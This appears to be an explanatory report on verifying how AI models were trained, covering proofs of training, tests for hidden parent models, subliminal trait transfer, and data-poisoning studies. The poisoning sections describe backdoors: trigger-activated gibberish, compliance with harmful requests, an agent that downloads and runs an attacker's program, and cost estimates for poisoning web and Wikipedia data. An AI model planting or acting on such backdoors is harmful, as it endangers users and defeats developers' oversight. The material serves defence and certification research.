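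The developer first rewrites the training as a very long list of equations between whole numbers. Most of the work in a language model is multiplying tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a sum of products. A method called sumcheck lets the verifier check such a sum without adding it up. For a sum of about a million terms, this takes 20 short rounds. In each round the verifier sends a random number, and the developer's reply has to fit its previous reply. A developer that started with a false total would almost certainly contradict itself by the end. For operations that don't reduce to adding and multiplying, the developer proves that each pair of input and output appears in a public table of correct answers.

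The data and weights stay secret, but *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the public part of the proof essentially contains the training method, which is often a trade secret too. A developer might therefore still object to such a proof.

### What the proofs cost

Early systems handled only small models. Liu and Sharma report that *zkDL* (2023), which its designers called the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training, took just under a second per step for a model with 10 million weights. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that Kaizen, from 2024, needed about 15 minutes per step for the image classifier VGG-11.

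In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) handled much larger language models by proving LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that needs little compute. LoRA trains only an adapter (a small set of extra weights) and leaves the base model unchanged. They tested six models with 3 billion to 13 billion weights on one data-centre processor. Proving one training step on one example took 122 to 249 seconds, and the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. The verifier checked the result in less than 4 seconds.

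Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving a training step takes about 1,000 times as long as running it, in large part because the proof has to account for every intermediate number in the calculation. For a model with 7 billion weights, one step used about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and it fitted on the processor only because the software handled one layer at a time.

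Proof and commitments together took about 13 minutes for the slowest of the six models. At that rate, proving a fine-tuning run that processes 10,000 examples one at a time would take about 93 days on one processor if no step could reuse another's commitments. Several processors could share the work, so a company might accept this for a small but important fine-tuning job, such as a medical one.

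If the same ratio of 1,000 held for pretraining, proving the larger Olmo model's 45-day main run on the same hardware would take more than 120 years.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports much faster proofs, at 17 to 31 seconds per LoRA step, combined into one certificate that takes less than 0.2 seconds to check. Xia and colleagues list the model's size as not reported, so it is hard to tell how much of an improvement this is.

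The largest model in Xia and colleagues' comparison of training proofs has thirteen billion weights, and its proof covers only the fine-tuning, not the training of the base model. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) is more optimistic about verifying the training of the largest models. It also stresses the need for such verification, because rules that depend on how much computation a developer used currently rely on the developer's own report.

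### Proofs of results and questions about hidden data

Liang and colleagues avoid most of the computation by having the developer prove how well the finished model performs instead of how it was trained. The developer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves the committed model's score on it. The amount of computation doesn't depend on how long the training took. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, although the researchers timed these operations separately in a prototype and didn't run a complete audit.

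Liang and colleagues call this a proof of training, but it is closer to a supervised exam. The developer can't swap in a better model after seeing the questions, and the auditor can't see the weights. The proof doesn't establish what the model learned from, so the model may still have trained on the questions if they were already on the public web.

Even with a complete proof of training, a certifier couldn't read the dataset, which might be pirated or poisoned. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a partial remedy called ZkAudit. The developer commits to the data and weights and proves that the weights were trained on that data, and auditors can later request calculations on both. An examiner could ask how many of her test questions appear word for word in the training data and get a proven answer without seeing the rest of the data. She couldn't use this method to find out whether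 the developer had permission to use a book.

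## Tests for an undeclared parent model, and traits passed from model to model

Signed records and proofs of training need the developer's cooperation. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model and claims to have trained its own from scratch is unlikely to offer either. The family trees on Hugging Face show only the parents that uploaders declare. Outsiders can still compare the finished model with its suspected parent. Parentage matters to a certifier even when it raises no licensing issue, because a model can pick up traits from a related model through data that look harmless.

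### Comparing answers to random prompts

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, describe a test that only prompts the models and doesn't need their weights. The tester gives the suspect model and its alleged parent the same unfinished sentences, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile", and compares only the next token each model picks. She avoids sentences like "To be or not to", which almost any model would finish the same way. The models' similarity is the share of prompts on which they agree.

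No fixed level of agreement between two models proves that one is the parent of the other. Among the 57 base models in one of the paper's test sets, pairs of models agreed on 33% of prompts on average. GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 Medium agreed on 64%, although neither is a fine-tuned version of the other.

The tester therefore also measures how often the suspect agrees with several control models, which do similar work but can't be its parent. Suppose the suspect agrees with its alleged parent on 600 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 500. A standard test for comparing two proportions divides the gap by the variation to expect from chance:

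*z* = (0.60 − 0.50) ÷ √(2 × 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 4.5

If the true rates were equal, a gap this large in the parent's favour would appear about four times in a million.

The alleged parent has to beat every control in this way. More comparisons make a false match more likely, so the tester tightens the threshold with the Holm-Bonferroni method. For each control, she calculates the probability that such a gap would arise by chance, then sorts these probabilities from smallest to largest. With ten controls, the smallest must be below 0.05 ÷ 10, the next below 0.05 ÷ 9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. If any comparison fails, the tester does not name a parent.

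This procedure limits the risk of a false result from an unlucky choice of prompts to 5%. It can't establish that a close resemblance means parentage. The only way to check that assumption is to try the test on models whose parents are known.

### How often the test is right

Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on two sets of models from Hugging Face. The first had 10 popular base models with 1 billion to 4 billion weights, and 100 fine-tuned descendants. The second had 57 smaller base models and 531 other models, 383 of which had a known parent among the 57. The test had to pick the parent from all the base models, which also served as the controls. In the table, precision is the share of the test's positive results that were correct, and recall is the share of derived models whose parent it found.

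| Prompts per model | First set: precision | First set: recall | Second set: precision | Second set: recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With 3,000 prompts, recall was 89% in the first set and 82% in the second.

Testing with more prompts identifies more parent models but also produces more false accusations. If a suspect model agrees with one model on 52% of prompts and with another on 50%, the difference is not statistically significant with 1,000 prompts but is with 10,000. The higher agreement may be due only to two developers training on similar text.

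The choice of controls matters even more. With only four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55% in the first set and below 10% in the second, which included specialised models for fields such as medicine and programming. Two programming models are likely to agree more with each other than with a general model, so a tester with no other programming model as a control could easily mistake one for the other's parent. A tester may also miss the real parent if a control secretly descends from it, because that control will agree with the suspect too.

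Heavy fine-tuning can also erase the resemblance. Nikolić and colleagues didn't try the test against developers who deliberately disguise a model's answers. They left non-English models out of the second set for lack of suitable controls, and the largest models they tested were far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

If the tester already suspects a particular parent, precision rises to almost 100%. However, the wrong suspects in that experiment were base models picked at random. In a real dispute, accusations usually arise because the two models already seem alike, and the test is most likely to be wrong in those cases.

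Precision also depends on how many of the tested models have a parent to find. All the descendants in the first set did, and so did 72% of the 531 models in the second. A certifier would hope that a smaller share of applicants had a hidden parent. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 applicants hide a parent, and that the test finds 80% of the hidden parents but wrongly flags 5% of the other applicants. It would flag 40 dishonest developers and about 48 honest ones.

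### Comparing the weights

A tester who has both models' weights can get much better evidence. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually changes them only a little, whereas large networks that start from different random weights probably end up far apart, as Choi and colleagues argued for their protocol. The evidence is especially clear if the developer merged a LoRA adapter into the model, because subtracting the parent's weights then leaves only the adapter, which has a simple mathematical structure that two separate training runs would practically never produce.

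When Nikolić and colleagues compiled their second set, they used the models' names, descriptions and similar weights as signs of parentage, so some of their labels may be wrong. If an uploader hid a parent and these checks missed it, the test's correct detection of that parent would have been counted as a false positive.

Comparing weights has limits too. A developer can reorder the units inside a network without changing its answers, so a simple position-by-position comparison could miss the relationship. Comparing weights also can't identify a teacher that contributed only its outputs. It is ambiguous whether a teacher counts as a parent at all, and the benchmark lists DistilGPT2 as a base model although its developers distilled it from GPT-2.

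Some developers prepare for disputes by building a hidden mark into a model during training, then looking for it in suspected copies. They have to add the mark before release, it may make the model slightly worse, and fine-tuning often removes it.

A certifier should investigate a positive result from the prompt test rather than refuse a certificate because of it. Unlike a rival company, the certifier can require access to the weights as a condition of certification and compare them in confidence. An innocent developer could also provide early checkpoints to show that training began from random weights, and a verifier could check these by repeating some of the early training.

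### Preferences hidden in number sequences

Certifiers may want to identify a model's parent to find the descendants of a faulty model or to check the parent's licence terms. A less obvious reason may be "subliminal learning", in which a student model can acquire a teacher's trait from data that never mention it. Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025 and published their work in *Nature* in 2026.

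In the best-known version, the researchers use a system prompt (an instruction placed before every conversation) to tell the teacher that it loves owls. They ask it to continue sequences of numbers and discard any reply that contains anything but numbers. They then train the student, a fresh copy of the teacher's base model, on the remaining replies. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names owls more often than a control student trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction. Cloud and colleagues also reported the effect with code and written reasoning as the training data, and with harmful behaviour as the trait.

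Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the animal experiment and extended it to actors, politicians and chess moves in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They found that the effect is real but uneven. In one extreme case, a student based on the Chinese model Qwen mentioned Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, against 0.06% for the control student. But Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers with a strong preference for those animals. Chess moves transmitted preferences more weakly than numbers did, and Ministral 8B, a model from Mistral, showed almost no effect.

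A student normally has to share the teacher's base model for the effect to occur. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. An instruction to love cats shifts the activations in roughly the same direction whatever the text is about, and this slightly changes which random-looking numbers the teacher writes. A student that learns to imitate those numbers learns a similar shift, which also affects its answers about animals.

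Blank and colleagues tested this by intervening on both the teacher and the student. When they removed the shift from the teacher before it wrote the numbers, its students acquired almost none of the preference. When they cancelled the corresponding shift in a trained student, more than half of the effect disappeared. The explanation also accounts for why the teacher and student must share a base model. A different model would represent cats by a different direction, so training on the teacher's numbers would not shift it in that direction.

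### Is it an artefact of LoRA?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on how the student is trained. Most experiments with open models have used LoRA, whose adapter is a correction added to a table of weights *W*₀:

*W* = *W*₀ + (*α* ÷ *r*)*BA*

*B* and *A* are narrow tables that training adjusts, *r* is the adapter's rank (the number of columns in *B* and rows in *A*), and *α* controls the size of the correction. In a 4,000 by 4,000 table of weights, full fine-tuning can adjust all 16 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter has only 64,000 to adjust.

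Nief and colleagues mainly used two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3-4B. For each animal, a teacher that had been told to love it produced 10,000 usable number sequences, and the team normally repeated this six times. They trained students at different ranks, then put 50 questions to each student 100 times and counted the answers that contained the animal's name. The table gives some of the results for Qwen:

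| Animal | Before fine-tuning | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 9.5% | 10.7% | 39.0% | 12.3% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Eagle | 4.7% | 16.6% | 22.8% | 21.1% | 71.9% | 6.5% |
| Owl | 1.3% | 0.8% | 10.9% | 16.1% | 13.5% | 0.9% |
| Wolf | 8.9% | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 10.3% |

For each of these animals, the effect was strongest at an intermediate rank, had mostly vanished by rank 512, and disappeared under full fine-tuning. Dolphins showed no effect at any rank. Cloud and colleagues used rank 8 for their open models, so they would have missed most of the effect for eagles.

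Nief and colleagues think the student can match the teacher's numbers either by learning the pattern of digits directly or by learning the preference that produced it. LoRA seems to favour the second solution at some ranks. The researchers do not know why, or why the best rank differs between animals.

The effect also depended on the system prompt. Qwen's default prompt tells the model that it is Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. A student trained at rank 32 with this prompt named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the prompt was present, but in 12.9% when the researchers left it out. When they replaced it with one that introduced the model as ChatGPT, the figure was 19.9%. For cats and eagles, switching on the adapter only while the model processed the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect, and switching it off only for that word removed it.

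Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on traits reliably. But that fragility also makes a trait harder for an examiner to find. If she replaces the default prompt with her own instructions, she may miss a trait that appears for customers who keep the default. She would have to test the model with the prompts that the product will use.

### Evidence on full fine-tuning

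Blank and colleagues also found that full fine-tuning did not pass on the trait in three open models. The two studies disagree about the optimiser, the rule for turning errors into changes to the weights. Blank and colleagues report that the simplest optimiser, plain stochastic gradient descent, prevents the effect, but Nief and colleagues found that it passed on the trait about as well as the usual choice. Either result may depend on settings that the two teams chose differently.

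Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) later found the effect under full fine-tuning. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, they trained students on number sequences and then used them as the text encoder of an image generator. On the prompt "My favorite animal.", two fully fine-tuned cat students raised the share of cat pictures by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 9.9 points for LoRA students.

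This is a small experiment with one animal and one prompt, but it shows that the effect isn't always confined to LoRA. The amount of data may explain part of the disagreement. Amjith and colleagues used 100,000 number sequences for each teacher, while the two earlier teams used 10,000. In Amjith and colleagues' LoRA students, the shift in how the model represented unrelated pictures was nearly seven times as large with 100,000 sequences as with 10,000. But they also used a different base model and measured representations of pictures instead of written answers, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered.

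The experiment is also relevant to Fairly Trained's certificates for part of a product, because fine-tuning the encoder only on numbers altered the pictures even though the image-making part was unchanged.

Cloud and colleagues found their strongest and most consistent effects through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI has not disclosed the training method, so nobody outside the company can check whether it was LoRA. Researchers also can't repeat those experiments, because the service is no longer available for the models used in them.

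Even if subliminal learning turned out to occur only with LoRA, a certifier couldn't ignore it. LoRA is popular because it needs fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning, and companies that offer fine-tuning to customers often use it. A small developer that uses LoRA to adapt an open model, training on text generated by another version of the same model, would work under much the same conditions as these experiments.

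### Whether inspecting the data is enough

Research on subliminal learning supports the argument that inspecting a dataset can't replace a record of which model produced it. Reading the data doesn't help in these experiments because the sequences contain only numbers. Simple statistics may not help either. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a basic classifier to distinguish a teacher's sequences from the control sequences, it scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

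More elaborate methods do better but are unreliable. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested methods that estimate how far each training example pushed a model towards a given behaviour. In one Qwen model with a hidden preference for dogs, the 30% of examples that their best method ranked highest were enough to produce the whole effect. The ranking worked less well for elephants. In Olmo-3-7B, ranking whole examples gave almost no useful information except for dogs.

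The best signal overall came from "divergence tokens", the places where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. These made up about 10% of the data. To find them, Weckbecker and colleagues needed several versions of the teacher, each with a different favourite animal, so an inspector with only the dataset could not have done this. The other methods do not need the extra teachers, but they do require the inspector to know which behaviour to look for.

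Examining the student's weights looks more promising than examining its data. Amjith and colleagues subtracted the base model's weights from those of each LoRA student, then ranked 12,688 English words by how strongly the difference pointed towards them. The hidden trait ranked first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all 30. For students with the cat trait, "kitten" ranked first. A score based on the same method almost perfectly separated students with a trait from ten students without one.

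So far, this method works for traits that a word or short phrase can name. When the teacher hated the animal or colour, the highest-ranked words were often insults or words of disgust, and the researchers could recover the hated thing for only about half of the students. A habit of giving subtly bad medical advice might not correspond to any single word. The method also starts with a subtraction, so the certifier has to know the true base model. If the developer named the wrong one, the difference would include everything that separates two unrelated models and would probably be useless. The parentage tests could help her check the named base model first.

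The disputed findings narrow the argument for recording teachers but do not refute it. A certifier has little reason to fear hidden preferences in every synthetic dataset, because the effect is weak or absent in some models, for some traits and at some ranks, and it seldom passes between different base models. For example, if GPT-6 Astra's starting weights were unrelated to those of the GPT-5 models that wrote some of its training data, subliminal learning should be unlikely, though Astra could still pick up ordinary errors and opinions from that data. The certifier has more reason to worry when the student and teacher share a base model, because even a thorough inspection of the data might miss a transmitted trait.

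She would also need to know the teacher's system prompt, because in most of these experiments the teacher's preference came entirely from that prompt. A teacher told to love wolves and an ordinary control teacher can be the same version of Qwen, with the same weights and hash, yet students trained on their numbers turn out differently. The EU's template lets providers leave out the prompts, so the two datasets could have identical entries.

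## Poisoned training data and what records can reveal

Subliminal learning begins with a teacher model that the developer chose, but an outsider can also plant a behaviour by publishing text that developers later collect from the web. This kind of data poisoning might appeal to criminals, propagandists or a rival company. Recent experiments suggest that a few hundred documents can be enough to plant a simple behaviour. Lineage records would seldom expose those documents in advance.

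### The 250-document experiment

Researchers had usually measured poisoned data as a share of the training data, such as 0.1%. By that measure large models seemed fairly safe, because 0.1% of Olmo 3's 6 trillion tokens is 6 billion, far more text than most attackers could get into a dataset. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

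The researchers trained models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each model normally received about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of clean text. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

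The backdoor was deliberately crude. The model was supposed to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text otherwise. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it straight after pretraining. They had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable a text is) of the results. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

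The rise exceeded 200 in models of every size with 250 documents, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Larger models seem to need fewer examples to learn something, which may offset the extra clean text they are trained on.

Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in two smaller sets of experiments. In one, they continued training a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned one of Meta's Llama models to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the second attack. Obeying harmful requests is a more serious fault than writing gibberish, but this attacker would need access to the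 fine-tuning data, which developers usually select more carefully than web text.

The figure of 250 therefore applies to backdoors that produce gibberish in models with up to 13 billion weights. Olmo 3's training mix was about 23 times as large as the experiment's largest dataset, so applying the same number even to that model is an extrapolation. The researchers also left open whether such a backdoor survives the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant, and whether more complicated behaviours need more documents. Further training on clean text weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a speed that varied with how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned documents.

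### More serious behaviours

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a more dangerous backdoor through the later stages of training. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned each into an agent that carries out requests by typing commands on a computer. They poisoned the pretraining data but used clean data in the three later rounds of training, which resembled Olmo 3's. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to download and run a program from the attacker's server, and the attacker could replace that program at any time.

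They tried two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in ordinary work at that company. The table gives the share of prompts on which the finished agent produced the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts when poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data.

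| Weights | Company's name in a file path | Rare characters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without a trigger, the agents almost never produced the command. The poisoned models also did as well as clean ones on ordinary benchmarks. After pretraining, for instance, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

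The 92.7% figure can't be combined with the 250-document figure, because 0.1% of the data in this experiment came to about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut that to 2,500, the largest agent responded to the rare characters on 1.4% of prompts. With 50,000 documents, it responded on 0.8%. They ran each of these tests only once, and the lower rate with more documents suggests that chance had a large effect. The experiments show that a dangerous backdoor can survive clean fine-tuning, but they don't show that a few hundred documents can reliably plant one.

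It is also unclear whether larger models are generally more vulnerable. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, used poison that had no trigger and favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% poison, their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, chose the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, the gap was 2.6 points. The smallest model kept more of its bias, with 7.4 of its 18.6 points remaining. In the agent experiment, by contrast, the backdoor was strongest in the largest model. One possible reason is that fine-tuning includes many ordinary questions and answers, which could reduce a general bias, but almost never includes a rare trigger.

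Graf and colleagues also estimated how much poison could get into a dataset through public comments on web pages. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl had comments. When they inserted test comments into stored copies of these pages, 72% survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed Olmo 3's filters. Multiplying these three rates gives 0.13% of documents, about twice Wikipedia's share of Olmo 3's data. At that rate, an attacker would have to post on roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 of them into the final dataset. The researchers posted nothing on real websites, and some sites may block automated comments in ways that a stored page doesn't show.

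Medical misinformation can also do harm without a trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens with medical misinformation made models trained on it more likely to repeat medical errors. The poisoned models still matched clean ones on the public benchmarks that researchers routinely use to evaluate medical models, so a licensing board that relied on similar questions would probably have passed them.

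The medical result is expressed as a share of the training data, and nobody knows whether the number of documents would matter more, as it does for backdoors. In Olmo 3's training mix, 0.001% would be 60 million tokens, over 140 times as much text as the 250 documents contained. Adding clean text might dilute misinformation better than it dilutes a backdoor, because clean text can include true claims that contradict a false one about a drug, whereas a made-up trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the data.

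### Hashes and pages that change

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues had earlier examined how an attacker could get material into a dataset, in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). Many large image datasets, including LAION's, were lists of links. Some of the linked domain names had expired, so anyone could buy them and put different pictures at the old addresses. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B.

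A hash taken at collection deals with this attack. The dataset's publisher lists the hash of each image, and the download software rejects any file that doesn't match. Six of the datasets in the study have since added such hashes. But websites often resize or re-encode their images, and the check rejects these harmless changes too. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. A developer who applied the check strictly would lose the other 1.8 million.

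A hash cannot detect poisoning that happened before the publisher collected the page. Wikipedia, for example, publishes snapshots at regular intervals, and developers train on them. Volunteers undo most vandalism, often within minutes, but a snapshot keeps whatever was on the page when Wikipedia copied it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker who timed edits well could have changed 6.5% of the English articles in a snapshot if Wikipedia had done nothing to limit edits or block accounts. Every developer who downloaded that snapshot would have received the same poisoned articles, and the hashes would have matched.

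The researchers suggested that Wikipedia hold each snapshot for a day and apply the corrections that volunteer editors make in the meantime. Of the vandalism that editors eventually undo, they undo about 90% within that day. A developer who has recorded which snapshot it used could later check it for passages that editors removed soon after it was taken. Common Crawl has no such volunteers and no trusted original to compare with, so a hash of one of its pages only shows what the crawler received.

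A record that contains only hashes also can't show what changed. Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for signs that someone had already carried out the domain attack. They had the original pictures for one dataset, and found a single domain that had changed both owner and pictures and was now showing advertisements. Nobody had kept the original files for LAION-400M, so they had to compare numerical summaries of the images. They found no evidence of an attack on either dataset, but the search would have been easier if the publisher had archived the pictures.

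### Inspecting a sample

A certifier with access to the data could simply read some of it. Suppose that *k* of *N* documents are poisoned and she reads *n* of them, chosen at random. The chance that her sample contains at least one poisoned document is approximately

*P* = 1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)ⁿ

If 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, a random sample of 100,000 has about a 22% chance of including at least one, and a sample of a million has about a 92% chance. At one minute per document, reading a million would take one person more than eight years of full-time work.

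The inspector must also recognise a poisoned document when she reads it. If she has a 10% chance of recognising each one, her chance of success with a million documents falls from 92% to 22%. Gibberish is easy to see, but she might take it for a broken page because the web is full of it. The more effective of the two kinds of poison that Hu and colleagues tried read like ordinary technical writing. Recognising medical misinformation would take a reader who knows the subject.

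A hundred million documents is also a small dataset by current standards. Marin, an open project that publishes its sources, started with 18.7 billion. If 250 of those were poisoned, a random sample of a million would have about a 1.3% chance of containing one. The inspector would need to read 187 million documents to bring the chance back to 92%.

Software can check every document, but even a low error rate produces many mistakes in a large dataset. A filter that catches 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags one harmless document in a thousand would flag about 100,000 harmless documents and 248 poisoned ones in the dataset of 100 million. The developer could delete them all and lose little. This would work well against the gibberish backdoor, since even a filter that caught 60% would leave only 100 poisoned documents, and that number failed to create the backdoor in the experiment.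 But the attacker could plant more, and nobody can measure how well a filter detects kinds of poison its designers haven't thought of.

The inspector can improve these odds by using records to decide where to look. Suppose each document's record includes its web address and whether strangers could post on the page. If 3.4% of the 100 million documents came from such pages, and all 250 poisoned ones were among them, a random sample of 100,000 from that group would have about a 99.9% chance of containing at least one, compared with 22% for a sample of the same size from the whole dataset. She would still have to recognise the poisoned document, and if the attacker had used some other route, she would find nothing in that group.

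Graf and colleagues suggest two similar ways to use such records in filtering. A developer could give less weight to pages that accept anonymous posts, or compare copies of a page from different crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier. They also found that the processing code can rule out a route for poisoning. For example, automatically placed advertisements don't appear in the text that Common Crawl stores, so poison in them wouldn't reach a model trained on that text.

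Alber and colleagues' supplementary material shows that most mentions of medical concepts in The Pile come from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. An outsider can't easily alter those papers, although some of them are wrong. A certifier could use a breakdown by source to see which medical topics a model learned mainly from the open web.

Publishing all this detail would also help attackers. Graf and colleagues point out that open projects reveal their exact sources and filters, so an attacker can test in advance which texts would get through. A developer could instead show the most detailed records to a certifier in confidence, as with trade secrets. But secrecy would give only limited protection, because an attacker who posts widely enough doesn't need to know which pages a developer will use.

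Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run, since nobody can guarantee clean data. Alber and colleagues propose checking a medical model's answers against a database of established medical relationships. This check caught 91.9% of harmful content in their tests. Such checks need no lineage records and can work against undiscovered poison, but they miss some harmful content, about one item in twelve in the medical case.

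### After someone finds the poison

Most records become more useful once a poisoned document or its trigger is known:

| Record | Before anyone knows of the poison | After someone has found it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List of sources | Which sources strangers could have edited | Which models to examine first |
| Licences | Almost nothing | Perhaps who supplied the data |
| Hash of each page at collection | Whether the page has changed since then | Whether a developer has exactly that page |
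| Address and date of each page | Where poison is more likely | Other pages from the same site or period |
| Filtering code | What kinds of text would get through | Whether the poisoned page would have got through |
| Signed record of the training run | Which dataset the developer used, poisoned or not | Whether the model trained on the affected dataset |
| Checkpoints and order of the data | Almost nothing | When the behaviour appeared |

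Like signed records, Proof-of-Training-Data does not show that training data is free of poisoning. A developer who trains honestly on a poisoned dataset would pass its tests, and the tests would probably miss a few hundred undeclared documents.

Suppose a company's agent downloads an unknown program while tidying a customer's files. The engineers know which address it contacted, so they search the training data for that address and find 40 documents. If the company recorded each document's origin, they may see that all 40 came from comments posted in the same month. They can then examine other comments from those sites and that month, including any that name a different address. If the company kept only the combined text, without its origins, the engineers could delete the 40 documents but would not know where to look for the rest.

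A search that finds nothing wouldn't rule out poisoned data. Hu and colleagues cite research showing that an attacker can plant a backdoor without including the trigger in the training text. The agent may also have followed an instruction hidden in a file it had just read, in which case the training data didn't cause the behavior.

The engineers could also run the same request on saved checkpoints to see when the fault first appeared, but the result could be misleading. In the agent experiment, the harmful command was rare straight after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. It became common after the first round of fine-tuning, so engineers who relied on the checkpoints alone would have blamed the fine-tuning data, which was clean.

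The company and a certifier would next want to know which other models were trained on the same pages. A record that names only Common Crawl would barely narrow the search. According to Graf and colleagues, Common Crawl supplies all of FineWeb, the dataset used in the agent experiment, and 97% of the documents available for Olmo 3. The certifier would need to know which crawl each developer used, which most of the EU summaries leave out. If she also had the filtering code, she could run the poisoned pages through each developer's filters to see which filters would have kept them. She would then add any models derived from those developers' models to her list of possibly affected models, because clean fine-tuning may not have removed the backdoor.

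If she knows the trigger, she can test every model on her list. The backdoor planted with 2,500 documents worked on only 1.4% of prompts, but trying about 210 prompts 32 times each would give her a 95% chance of seeing a backdoor that weak work at least once. The test takes so little compute that she might skip the tracing and run it on every model she has certified. She would still need lineage records to warn people who use models she hasn't certified.

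Medical misinformation is harder to deal with, because it has no trigger to test and the usual benchmarks don't reveal the damage. She could ask each model about the false claims she has found, but the same source may have spread others she hasn't found. A list of the models trained on that source may be the only practical place to start.

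## Attempts to degrade a rival's model

Some people who damage AI models on purpose see it as self-defence. Artists alter pictures that image generators might train on, and AI companies change answers that competitors might copy. Some strategists expect states to sabotage each other's AI projects. Certification would give rivals another target, because they could try to get a certificate revoked without harming the model.

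### Artists and website owners

A website owner can ask crawlers to stay away but can't force them to. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) proposes a stronger deterrent, a tool that alters pictures in ways people can't see but that teach an image generator a false association. After training on enough altered pictures of dogs, a model might draw a cat when someone asks for a dog. The tool is meant to make scraping without permission too risky for developers.

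Nightshade works because even a huge dataset contains relatively few pictures of any one subject. LAION-Aesthetics has 600 million captioned pictures, but more than 92% of the nouns that Shan and colleagues checked each appeared in the captions of less than 0.04% of the pictures. The altered pictures only have to outweigh the normal pictures of the same subject, not the whole dataset.

In laboratory tests on four image models, 50 altered pictures changed what the model drew for a chosen word 70% to 80% of the time, and 200 did so more than 84% of the time. The damage also spread to related words, so poisoning "dog" spoiled the pictures for "puppy" and "husky". Poisoning 250 words in one version of Stable Diffusion, with 100 pictures for each, sharply reduced the quality of all its pictures.

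These numbers probably make the attack look easier than it would be in practice. For three of the four models, the researchers added the altered pictures while continuing to train an existing model. For the model they trained from scratch, the number of altered pictures needed grew in proportion to the number of normal pictures of the subject, at a ratio of about 2%. If the same ratio held for LAION-Aesthetics, where about 600,000 pictures are linked to the word "dog", corrupting that word would take at least 12,000 altered pictures. One artist couldn't supply that many, but the users of a popular tool might.

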